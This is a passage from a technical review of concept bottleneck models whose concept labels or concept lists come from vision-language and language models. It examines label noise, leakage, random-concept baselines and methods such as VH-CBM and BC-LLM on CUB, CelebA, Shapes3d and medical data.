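Cross-entropy gives s = m. With CPO, m = 0.9 gives s = 0.75, and m = 0.6 gives about 0.55. The decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but the student is less confident. This is consistent with the higher uncertainty Penaloza and colleagues observed in models trained with CPO.

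The experiments support CPO better than the proof does. Penaloza and colleagues used joint training on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a face dataset for which they used six concepts. They flipped each concept label with probability p, from 0.1 to 0.4. Standard CBMs trained with CPO lost less task accuracy than those trained with cross-entropy, and on CUB and CelebA interventions remained useful until p reached about 0.4. Even without flips, CPO raised task accuracy on CUB from 75.3 to 80.0 percent.

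In another test, they confined the errors to groups of related concepts, as when an annotator marks red wings as brown. They measured concept quality by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). On CUB at p = 0.4, the CPO model had a task accuracy of 78.0 percent and a concept AUC of 0.695, compared with 68.2 percent and 0.652 for the cross-entropy model. With clean labels, the CPO model's AUC was 0.952. The errors therefore lowered its task accuracy by only two points but removed more than half of its concepts' advantage over guessing.

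CPO did not always help. On CelebA with clean labels, it lowered the concept AUC from 0.873 to 0.857. On AwA2 with grouped errors at p = 0.4, task accuracy was the same with either loss. The probabilistic CBM, a different design, gained more from interventions on AwA2, although its concepts were worse to begin with.

### Robots with known concepts

Even the "clean" labels in CUB contain errors. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem by generating pictures of robots from known body parts and assigning each robot to one of two types by a known rule. Their generator can vary the quality and source of the concept labels and how many are missing. They mainly compare true labels with labels from CLIP for the same 12 concepts, rather than raising a flip rate step by step.

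With true labels, setting the concepts to their true values raised a CBM's accuracy from 77.6 to 85.7 percent. With CLIP's labels, the same corrections lowered it from 71.9 to 53.6 percent. To find out why, the researchers rounded the CLIP-labeled model's own concept predictions to yes or no. On the robots that received interventions, rounding lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on average, compared with 14.7 points for the true values. Most of the harm therefore came from removing leaked information that the model depended on. Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of label quality, because the CLIP-labeled model uses the design of Oikarinen and colleagues and the other is a standard CBM.

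### Random flips and repeated mistakes

Skirzyński and colleagues also show that two sources of corrections can have similar overall accuracy but differ widely in how much they help. They had a simulated expert and a language model correct the concepts of a CBM trained on true labels. Both were right about 80 percent of the time. The expert's errors were spread evenly, while the language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. The expert's answers produced 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11 percent. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the results reversed. The experiment tested corrections to a finished model rather than training labels, but an AI labeler's errors can be concentrated in the same way.

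Park and colleagues tried several less uniform kinds of corruption, such as flipping neighboring concepts together or confining errors to groups like wing color, and got broadly similar results. But an AI labeler's errors often depend on what a photograph shows, and they didn't test that kind of error.

They also had ChatGPT label each bird species, using the existing list of concepts. By their measure, its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8 percent of the time, yet a CBM trained on them identified 68.5 percent of the birds. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points, compared with 16.6 points when 10 percent of labels were flipped at random. The loss was probably smaller because ChatGPT's labels were the same for every photograph of a species. The second stage can recognize a species from any consistent pattern of labels, even if the labels are wrong. Random flips sharply reduce task accuracy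 by breaking up these patterns, but consistent mistakes can change what the concepts mean with little effect on accuracy.

Remedies for random flips offer little protection against consistent labeling errors, so a CBM that withstands 40 percent random flips may still copy everything its AI labeler consistently gets wrong. For the harmless dialect texts that Labeler B always marked as hostile, m = 1, and the balance point is 1 under both CPO and cross-entropy. Asking a person to check the least certain concepts doesn't help either, because a student that has learned a consistent mistake will be confident about it.

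## Comparing machine labels with expert labels

Flipping labels on purpose shows how errors affect a student, but not which errors an AI labeler makes. To study those errors, Debole and colleagues had three vision-language models (VLMs) label images that already had reference labels. They then trained students on the VLMs' labels and compared these students with a concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained on the reference labels. Every model used the experts' concept list.

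### How well the labelers did

The study used three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of an object in a room, and the task is to tell whether the object is a red pill. The 42 concepts are ten colors each for the floor, wall and object, plus eight sizes and four shapes. In CelebA, the task is to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". CUB has the usual 112 concepts and 200 bird species.

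One labeler, CLIP, only produces scores, so the researchers used some of the reference labels to fit a cutoff for each concept. A developer without reference labels could not do this. Another labeler, Grounding DINO, is a detector that draws a box around whatever part of an image matches a phrase. The third, LLaVA-Phi3 (LLaVA for short), is a small model that answers questions about images. If LLaVA did not give a clear yes or no after a second prompt, the researchers recorded the concept as absent.

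The table gives each labeler's precision, followed by its recall:

| | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The reference labels are most reliable for Shapes3d, since they come from the program that drew the pictures. Each picture has exactly five of the 42 concepts, so random guessing would give a precision of about 0.12, and LLaVA did no better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures are too unlike the images the VLMs learned from, and doubt that VLMs have trouble with colors and shapes as such. The concept names probably made the labeling harder, because sizes have names such as "slightly big" and "very big", and a single picture doesn't show where one ends and the next begins.

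The averages for CelebA and CUB seem to count "absent" answers as well as "present" ones. If so, guessing would score about 0.5, and Grounding DINO on CelebA and CLIP on CUB were barely better than that. People would also disagree about some CelebA concepts, such as "attractive" and "big nose".

### Why the bird labels look so good

Grounding DINO's scores of 0.97 and 0.90 on CUB are far above all others in the table, but they may be a poor measure of how well it recognizes what is in a photograph. Debole and colleagues used the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues as the reference, and these describe species rather than individual photographs.

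*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares these labels with the original ones, which were made by a single crowd worker per photograph. The two sets agreed on about 82 percent of image–concept pairs. Agreement was only 84 percent for the labels the workers were most certain of, so hesitant workers don't explain the difference. In some disagreements, the species label includes a leg color that the photograph doesn't show, or leaves out the plumage of the less photographed sex. In others, the worker was wrong, for example by marking tail concepts when only the bird's head was visible.

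A labeler that judged each photograph by what it shows should agree with the species labels about as often as the crowd workers did. Grounding DINO's precision and recall imply that it agreed with those labels more than 95 percent of the time, so it probably had some information about the species.

The labeling procedure may explain the detector's higher scores on the species dataset. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), who introduced Grounding DINO as a labeler for CBMs in *VLG-CBM*, asked it only about the concepts listed for each photograph's class and recorded all others as absent. Debole and colleagues don't say whether they kept this step. If they did, they would probably have used each species' reference labels as its list. The detector could then have produced almost no false positives, and its recall would only show how often it found concepts the researchers already expected to be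 there. The much lower scores on Shapes3d and CelebA fit this explanation, because those datasets have only two classes each and a list of concepts per class would rule out very little.

LLaVA received each image's class in its prompt, which appears in an earlier version of the study by Debole and colleagues. The class comes first, followed by a question about whether the concept is present. For a bird, LLaVA could answer from general knowledge of the species without using the photograph. For a CelebA face, the class is the person's gender, so LLaVA had the answer to the task before it labeled concepts such as a goatee or lipstick.

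Marking a concept absent when the labeler was never asked about it also creates wrong labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that did this with another detector, OWLv2. A human check of 453 image–concept pairs showed that the unasked concepts could not be assumed absent. Leaving them out of the concept loss instead changed ImageNet task accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so task accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. De Santis and colleagues use a third label value for images that their labeler never processed.

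Species-level labels also inflate the expert-labeled CBM's concept score, because a model can get every concept right by recognizing the species and outputting the concepts assigned to it. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the crowd workers' labels for each photograph, the best one identified 37.5 percent of the birds, while widely used CBMs identify over 70 percent. The crowd labels are noisy, so a model that detects concepts more accurately than the crowd workers could beat 37.5 percent without this shortcut. But the researchers also built a model that computes each concept from a small patch of the photograph. When trained on the species-level labels, it often relied on the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. In the expert-labeled model of Debole and colleagues, the concept layer takes as input 200 outputs of a network pretrained on CUB, which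 has 200 species. Its high concept score therefore partly measures how well it recognizes species.

### Good answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues trained five kinds of model on each dataset. A standard CBM learned from the reference labels, a baseline called Naïve learned from LLaVA's labels, and VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, learned from Grounding DINO's. The other two were LF-CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, and LaBo, by Yang and colleagues. Each cell below gives the task score (F1, which combines precision and recall), then the concept score.

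| Model | Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On Shapes3d, LF-CBM finds red pills almost as well as the expert-labeled model, although its concept score is much lower (0.31 vs. 0.99). On CelebA, every VLM-labeled model matches or beats the expert-labeled one at the task, but its concepts are worse.

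Debole and colleagues define their concept scores as ROC-AUC, the measure that Penaloza and colleagues used, but the scores are probably areas under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, so a score of 0.31 would mean that LF-CBM usually ranks pictures without a concept above pictures with it. However, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.72 for LF-CBM on Shapes3d, with the same task score as before. On the precision-recall measure, guessing scores about as much as the share of images that have the concept, which averages 0.14 on Shapes3d, 0.22 on CelebA and 0.20 on CUB. If the earlier scores use this measure, LF-CBM's concepts on Shapes3d are poor but clearly better than guessing.

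The main finding holds after this correction, since 0.72 is still far below the expert-labeled model's 0.99. The result is even starker on CUB, where LF-CBM's ROC-AUC is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, but its task score is 0.67, compared with 0.69 for the expert-labeled model.

A theorem by Srivastava and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a network describes each image with d numbers, and each of k "concepts" is just a random weighted sum of them. A linear second stage tries to reproduce a classifier that uses the original numbers with weights w. Its expected squared error is at most

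λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the numbers in any direction. With 200 numbers, 112 random concepts lower this limit by 56 percent, and 200 random concepts lower it to zero. The second stage can simply undo the mixing. This may also be why the VLM-labeled models did worse on CUB than in their original publications, which used between 370 and more than 2,000 concepts instead of 112.

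The five models differ in more than their labels. On Shapes3d and CelebA, for example, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM use CLIP's image network, while the standard CBM uses ResNet-18. Naïve also uses ResNet-18, so comparing it with the standard CBM comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels. Replacing the reference labels with LLaVA's lowered the concept score from 0.99 to 0.17 on Shapes3d, from 0.75 to 0.51 on CelebA and from 0.91 to 0.43 on CUB.

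Debole and colleagues also scored the labelers themselves on this measure, which makes it possible to compare each student with its labeler:

| Labeler and student | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP → LF-CBM | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO → VLG-CBM | 0.56 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
| LLaVA → Naïve | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.43 |

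The scores for Grounding DINO and LLaVA are rough because yes-or-no answers give only one real point on the curve. Still, no student beat its labeler by more than 0.03. If the labelers' errors had been mostly random, students with tens of thousands of training images should have been clearly better than their labelers, like Labeler A's student. Instead, LF-CBM's concepts were almost exactly as good as CLIP's.

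### Leakage, entanglement and impurity

Debole and colleagues used three more scores to find out what else the concepts contain. Their leakage score starts by ordering the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the correct output, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's predictions of the same concepts. If gap(ℓ) is the F1 score of the second classifier minus that of the first, then

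LEAK = Σℓ max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (k × Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score with true concepts, so that the maximum is 1. In a test with simulated data, purely random concepts scored 0.02, and concepts with the correct output mixed into them scored between 0.58 and 0.96.

On Shapes3d, the expert-labeled model scored 0.18, LF-CBM 0.64 and LaBo 0.81. On CelebA, the expert-labeled model scored 0.41, VLG-CBM 0.92 and Naïve 0.99. A plausible reason for Naïve's near-maximal score is that LLaVA's prompt includes the person's gender. Naïve's "wearing lipstick" output may therefore reflect LLaVA's association of lipstick with women rather than what the image shows.

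On CUB, all the VLM-labeled models had leakage scores of 0.02 or less, but this is weak evidence that they don't leak. The species-level labels are enough to identify each species, so once the first classifier has enough of them, using predicted concepts instead can hardly improve accuracy. LaBo also classifies so few birds correctly that it has little information to leak.

The second score, disentanglement, measures whether each predicted concept tracks a single true one. The researchers train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to work out the true concepts from the predicted ones. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of predicted concept i's usefulness that goes toward true concept j. The score of concept i is

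Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ

A concept's score is 1 if it helps predict only one true concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. LF-CBM averaged 0.28 on Shapes3d, which is what a concept would score if it were equally useful for about 15 of the 42 true concepts. LF-CBM's "green object" concept also carries information about green and lime floors, green and lime walls, and lime objects, so it seems to mean something closer to "there is green in this picture". LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores directly, shows nearly the same pattern, so LF-CBM probably got this concept from CLIP.

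Some concepts tend to occur together, such as makeup and lipstick, so the third score, impurity, compares the relationships among predicted concepts with those among the true ones. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't match at all. Models trained on expert labels scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and those trained on VLM labels scored between 0.10 and 0.20.

Across 75 training runs, models with better concept scores also had higher disentanglement (a rank correlation of 0.86) and lower impurity (−0.76). Task scores rose with leakage (0.64). The five runs of each model on a dataset were nearly identical, so there are only about 15 independent cases, and these correlations are less certain than they would be with 75. On CelebA, better task scores went with worse concept scores.

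### Spreading a few expert labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues propose a compromise called VH-CBM (for "vision-plus-human-guided"). An expert labels a few hundred images, and the VLM only identifies which other images resemble them.

The list of numbers that CLIP produces for an image, called an embedding, works like a position on a map. For each concept, VH-CBM fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value at one point from the known values at nearby points, and becomes less certain as those points get farther away. The similarity of two images with embeddings a and b is

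K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them, and α and ρ are set during training. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61 percent of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is 1 percent. An expert's label for "red" therefore mainly affects images close to the one the expert saw. The method predicts mutually exclusive values such as colors together, so evidence for red counts against blue. A linear second stage then learns the task from these predictions on the full training set.

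The researchers start with 40 fully labeled images. In each of five rounds, they draw 95 images and request labels only for the concepts that the Gaussian process is least sure about, adding as many labels as 60 fully labeled images would need. The total is equivalent to fully labeling 340 images, or 0.7 percent of the training images in Shapes3d, 1.4 percent in CelebA and 7 percent in CUB. For CUB, that is still about 38,000 labels.

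They also added a medical dataset, Derma, with about 10,000 images of skin lesions. Its seven concepts are types of lesion, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Here 340 images are 4.8 percent of the training data. The table shows the ROC-AUC of the concepts and includes two versions of VH-CBM. One uses embeddings from CLIP, and the other uses embeddings from DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without human labels.

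| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB | Derma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all expert labels | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| CBM, 340 labeled images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| LaBo | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| LF-CBM | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On the skin lesions, VLG-CBM predicts the concepts no better than chance, and the two CLIP-based models do only slightly better. VH-CBM with DINOv3 matches the CBM that had labels for every training image, both on the concepts and on the task. But the concepts here are lesion types, which are themselves diagnoses, so this result doesn't show that the model could explain a diagnosis through features a doctor can check.

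Most of the improvement seems to come from the expert labels. An ordinary CBM trained on 340 labeled images had better concepts than all three VLM-labeled models, except VLG-CBM on CUB. With DINOv3's embeddings, a simple linear model trained on as many expert labels as VH-CBM did as well or slightly better on CelebA and Derma. The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. VH-CBM's calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset, where 0 is best. A linear model on CLIP's embeddings scored 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB, and the fully labeled CBM scored between 0.32 and 0.41. VH-CBM's users can therefore better judge which concept predictions to doubt.

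The CUB result again benefits from species-level labels. If the 340 photographs were chosen at random, they would include at least one from about 80 percent of the species. An embedding that groups photographs by species could then pass on the correct labels without representing wings or beaks separately.

VH-CBM's concepts still depend partly on the VLM. If the embedding places two kinds of image close together, a label for one spreads to the other until the expert has labeled some of both. If the embedding doesn't distinguish them at all, more labels won't help. On CelebA, VH-CBM's disentanglement is 0.40 to 0.43, compared with 0.75 for the fully labeled model.

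### Stronger labelers

Debole and colleagues tested three small labelers, none newer than 2024. They thought larger VLMs might give better labels but left them out because of their cost. Their results therefore show how models turn out when trained on labels from weak labelers, and give little evidence of how well the best models of 2026 would label the same images. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of a systematic study of how the choice of VLM affects CBMs as one of the field's basic problems.

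The existing comparisons are narrow. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with OWLv2 on 236 pairs of phrases about relations. In each pair, one phrase fits the image and a similar one doesn't. OWLv2 detected 99.6 percent of the fitting phrases and GPT-4o detected 89.4 percent. A labeler that answered "present" every time would detect 100 percent, so these figures alone don't show that OWLv2 is the better labeler.

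*CURE* (2025) reports a human check of GPT-4o's concept labels for reviews from Yelp and the film site IMDB. Seven people rated each label from 1 to 5 for how accurately it reflected the text. All of the Yelp ratings and 70 percent of the IMDB ratings were above 3. But the check covered only ten labels per dataset. Even if all ten Yelp labels were right, the true error rate could be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. The raters also judged only concepts that GPT-4o had assigned, so they could not find any it had missed.

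Evaluating better labelers will also require better reference labels. A model that judged bird photographs exactly as the crowd workers did would agree with CUB's species labels only 82 percent of the time and would rank below Grounding DINO.

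## Testing the concept lists that language models propose

Most developers of CBMs have no expert-written list of concepts like the ones Debole and colleagues used, so they ask a language model for one. The student can then learn only the concepts on that list. These lists contain some odd entries, and replacing the lists with random words often makes little difference to accuracy.

### How the lists are made

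Besides the most important features of each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the things most commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For a scuba diver, the features included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, this gave 177 concepts, which five automatic filters reduced to 142:

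| Reason for removal | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too similar to a class name | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Too similar to another concept | "the ocean" (they kept "the sea") | 154 |
| Low CLIP scores on the training images | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
| New layer can't reproduce CLIP's scores | "a wheel", "a house", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

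The fourth filter deleted "legs", although CIFAR-10 is full of horses, deer and dogs, perhaps because CLIP gives low scores on such small images.

Later systems use much the same procedure with newer language models. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reuses the prompts with GPT-3.5, and *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses two of them with GPT-4. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a version for chest x-rays in which GPT-4o writes the concept list and a medical version of CLIP scores the images. A clustering method then divides each concept's scores into "present" and "absent". It always produces two groups, so a concept that passed the filters but appeared in none of the x-rays would still get some "present" labels.

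LaBo, the system of Yang and colleagues, starts from 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, which another language model cuts into short phrases. LaBo then selects 50 phrases per class, favoring variety and phrases that CLIP associates with few classes. If pᵧ is the share of a phrase's association that goes to class y, it measures the latter by

D = Σᵧ pᵧ log pᵧ

A phrase that fits 200 bird species equally well scores −5.3, and one that fits a single species scores 0, the maximum.

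For VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues follow the GPT-3 recipe but filter the concepts with Grounding DINO. They drop a concept only if the detector doesn't find it in any training image.

### Odd entries that survived

LaBo's three most heavily weighted concepts for the arctic tern include "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". For the Barberton daisy, they include a scientific name that belongs to the dandelion and the fact that the daisy is named after a city. A photograph can't show any of this. These concepts were probably selected because CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it can associate a phrase with a species even when the phrase describes nothing visible. The selection score favors phrases linked to a single class in this way.

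A label-free CBM for recognizing scenes kept the concept "good acoustics". De Santis and colleagues found that machine-written concept lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". When they trained a version of VLG-CBM on these photographs, its main reason for classifying one lesion as melanoma was "cancer", which nearly restates the answer. Another reason was "ulceration in some cases", which can't be true or false of a single photograph.

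Other entries describe visible features that don't help tell the classes apart. LaBo's top concepts include "dark brown or black in color" for melanoma and "dark brown or black color" for ordinary moles.

Yang and colleagues had crowd workers judge 100 heavily weighted concepts in each of 11 datasets. On average, the workers called 5 percent of the concepts non-visual and 8 percent nonsensical, and found unfamiliar words in 10 percent. Most of the concepts make sense as phrases, but they often don't fit the images. When workers saw ten images of the class a concept was supposed to describe, they picked out only 24 percent as matching. Of the ten images that CLIP scored highest for a concept, they picked out 14 percent. Some datasets have very small images, which lowers both figures. When the researchers instead chose phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates, workers picked out 22.5 percent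 of CLIP's top ten images. LaBo's selection step thus seems to favor phrases that CLIP applies differently from people.

### Replacing the concepts with random ones

Task accuracy reveals little about the quality of a concept list. When Oikarinen and colleagues turned off all five of their filters on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 86.3 to 86.6 percent. For ImageNet, they had GPT-3 write a second list. Accuracy stayed at 71.9 percent, but the model sometimes explained the same photograph with quite different concepts. They also tried concepts from the ConceptNet database. It handles multi-word names poorly, so they looked up "great white shark" as "great", "white" and "shark" separately, and accuracy on ImageNet was still 71.5 percent.

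In 2023, An Yan and colleagues used random words as concepts. Srivastava and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues both report that, with a long enough list, the random words gave nearly the same accuracy as carefully chosen concepts.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network describes each bird by two numbers, redness r and size s. CLIP's score for any phrase is a weighted sum of the numbers it uses to describe an image, so the score for an irrelevant word is an arbitrary but repeatable measurement. Say the score for "pizza" is 2r + s and the score for "ladder" is r − s. Then

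(pizza + ladder) / 3 = r

A linear second stage can learn these weights and recognize red birds perfectly, but its explanation will then include pizza and ladders. Srivastava and colleagues proved that the same happens in larger networks once there are as many random concepts as internal numbers. The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as internal numbers.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. If the second stage can use only five concepts per class, it has much less room to combine arbitrary measurements. Their random baseline is an untrained layer that computes random weighted sums. With an NEC of 5, the models had these task accuracies:

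| Concepts | CUB, bird network | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 25.4% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| LF-CBM | 53.5% | 31.4% | 60.3% | 52.9% |
| LaBo | – | 42.0% | – | 24.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 60.4% | 73.2% | 59.7% |

The limit separates real concepts from random ones on ImageNet, but on CUB, with a network already trained on the dataset's 200 species, random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. That network's internal numbers already distinguish the species, so almost any mixture of them probably does too.

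De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM, which seems to pass this test easily, does almost as well with nonsense concepts. They replaced its bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" and kept the rest of the method. Its accuracy came close to the original network's 76.7 percent, although each prediction relied on only one or two concepts. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in photographs of the classes that list it. If only one species lists "bird pizza", only photographs of that species can be labeled "present" for it, and the student learns to recognize the species under that name. Limiting the number of concepts doesn't prevent this, because one such concept is enough to identify a species.

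De Santis and colleagues then ran the detector on every image for every concept. Accuracy fell with both real and random concepts, and the real ones gave only slightly higher accuracy than the random ones when each prediction relied on few concepts.

A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its "black wings" concept responds to black wings. The drop in accuracy when random words replace the concepts under the same limit is more useful, but it doesn't test any single concept, and a small drop doesn't prove that the names are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten images that most strongly activated each concept in their ImageNet model. The workers agreed that the name fit in 76 percent of ratings, compared with 65 percent for automatic descriptions of units in an ordinary network. But the ten strongest images are little help in interpreting a concept's middling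 values, which the second stage also uses.

A short explanation, such as a list of the model's top five reasons, can also leave out much of what drives a decision. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species on CUB, 49 percent of the label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81 percent of LaBo's.

### Searching for better concepts

Instead of fixing a list in advance, a developer can let the data correct the language model's suggestions. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, do this with a method called BC-LLM. It keeps a short list of K concepts, usually between 4 and 10, and repeatedly tries to replace one of them:

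1. It drops one concept and finds which key phrases in a random half of the data best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
2. A language model reads these phrases and proposes about ten replacements, written as yes-or-no questions.
3. The language model answers each question for every example.
4. BC-LLM checks how well the old and new lists predict the other half of the data, and decides whether to switch.

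With a single candidate, it accepts the switch with probability

min(1, P(held-out outcomes | new list) / P(held-out outcomes | old list))

The search always accepts a candidate that makes the held-out outcomes more likely. If a candidate makes them a third as likely, the search accepts it a third of the time, which helps it escape lists that no single replacement can improve.

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, a search that runs long enough spends nearly all its time on the best list, even if the language model's initial estimates of which concepts matter are poor. The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that one list is better than all others by a fixed margin, and that the number of concepts the language model might propose doesn't grow too fast with the data. It also assumes that, whatever the other K − 1 concepts are, the best available addition is a missing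 member of the best list, and that the language model proposes it with at least some fixed probability η. The proof therefore doesn't apply if the language model never proposes one of the concepts on the best list.

The theorem also guarantees little about speed. In the proof, the chance of reaching the best list within one round of K replacements is at least η to the power K. With η = 0.1 and K = 4, this lower bound is 1 in 10,000 per round, and the experiments ran at most five rounds. The key phrases should make the search much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that five rounds are enough.

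The assumption that matters most for what the concepts mean is in the definitions, which treat a concept as a function that assigns a value to each example. In practice the language model supplies those values, so the "best" list is the one whose values, as the language model assigns them, best predict the outcome. The theorem therefore protects against bad suggestions but not against systematic errors in the labels. For example, if the language model answers "yes" to "Does the patient smoke?" whenever a note mentions a relative who smokes, the search can converge on that mislabeled concept with complete confidence.

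Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on hospital notes, using outcomes they generated from five known concepts, including smoking, drug use and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcomes as well as a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that was given the true concepts. Even with 800 notes, BC-LLM kept several versions of the smoking question because their answers were too similar to tell apart.

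### Lists by people and lists by models

Few studies compare expert and machine-written lists for the same task, and most of these measure task accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3 percent on CUB with GPT-3's concepts, compared with 59.6 percent for a post-hoc CBM with the experts' concepts. Yang and colleagues report 71.8 percent for LaBo and 52.6 percent for an earlier method that used CLIP with descriptions written by people. These gaps are weak evidence that GPT-3 chose better concepts, because random concepts reached 68.9 percent on CUB in tests by Srivastava and colleagues, which is also higher than the result for either human-written list.

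Feng and colleagues made a stricter comparison, allowing each model at most ten concepts. They divided CUB into 37 bird families and trained a model to tell apart the species in each. BC-LLM averaged 68.0 percent, although the researchers did not tell the language model that the task was to identify species. A CBM that used CUB's human-made concepts and labels averaged 65.8 percent, which is effectively a tie because the uncertainty is about 7 points either way. A CBM that chose from 370 concepts GPT-3 had proposed without seeing any data averaged 55.5 percent. This suggests that proposing concepts after looking at the data helps more than having a machine write the list. But the human-made concepts came with noisy crowd labels and the others with a language model's labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lists.

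The same study includes the closest medical comparison. A hospital already had a model that used test results and similar records to predict which heart failure patients would return. BC-LLM added four concepts from the patients' notes, which raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 patients, with an uncertainty of about 0.06 either way. Four clinicians rated each concept's relevance from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods 2.1 or less. The clinicians liked that some of BC-LLM's concepts, such as whether the patient had a follow-up appointment, pointed to something the hospital could change. But the list also included "complex medical history", which two doctors could easily judge differently. The relevance ratings also don't show whether the clinicians would have answered the questions about each patient as the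 language model did.

### Concepts from inside a trained classifier

De Santis and colleagues, who start from patterns inside a trained classifier, call their model a Mechanistic CBM. They find the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the classifier's internal numbers a as a new list h, from which it can compute a close copy â of the originals. It minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|

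The second term pushes most entries of h to zero. On CUB, only about 8 of the 512 entries are active for a typical photograph. Each entry that matters to the classifier becomes a candidate concept, which GPT-4.1 names and then labels.

This produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. When about five concepts accounted for 95 percent of each decision, Mechanistic CBMs were 73.7, 72.8 and 72.2 percent accurate on these datasets, compared with 58.1, 61.4 and 62.2 percent for Label-free CBMs. On birds, the real names also beat random words when three to five concepts accounted for the decision, but the two were about equal at ten or more.

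The candidate patterns for the list come from the classifier, so the list can contain distinctions that no expert or language model would have thought of. But GPT-4.1 determines what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues regard each name as a guess about what a pattern responds to, so they train a new layer on GPT-4.1's labels instead of using the patterns themselves as the student's concepts. If GPT-4.1 misnames a pattern, the student learns GPT-4.1's interpretation of that name. This may have happened with the images of moles, where some concepts refer to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 was reacting to the highlighting they had added.

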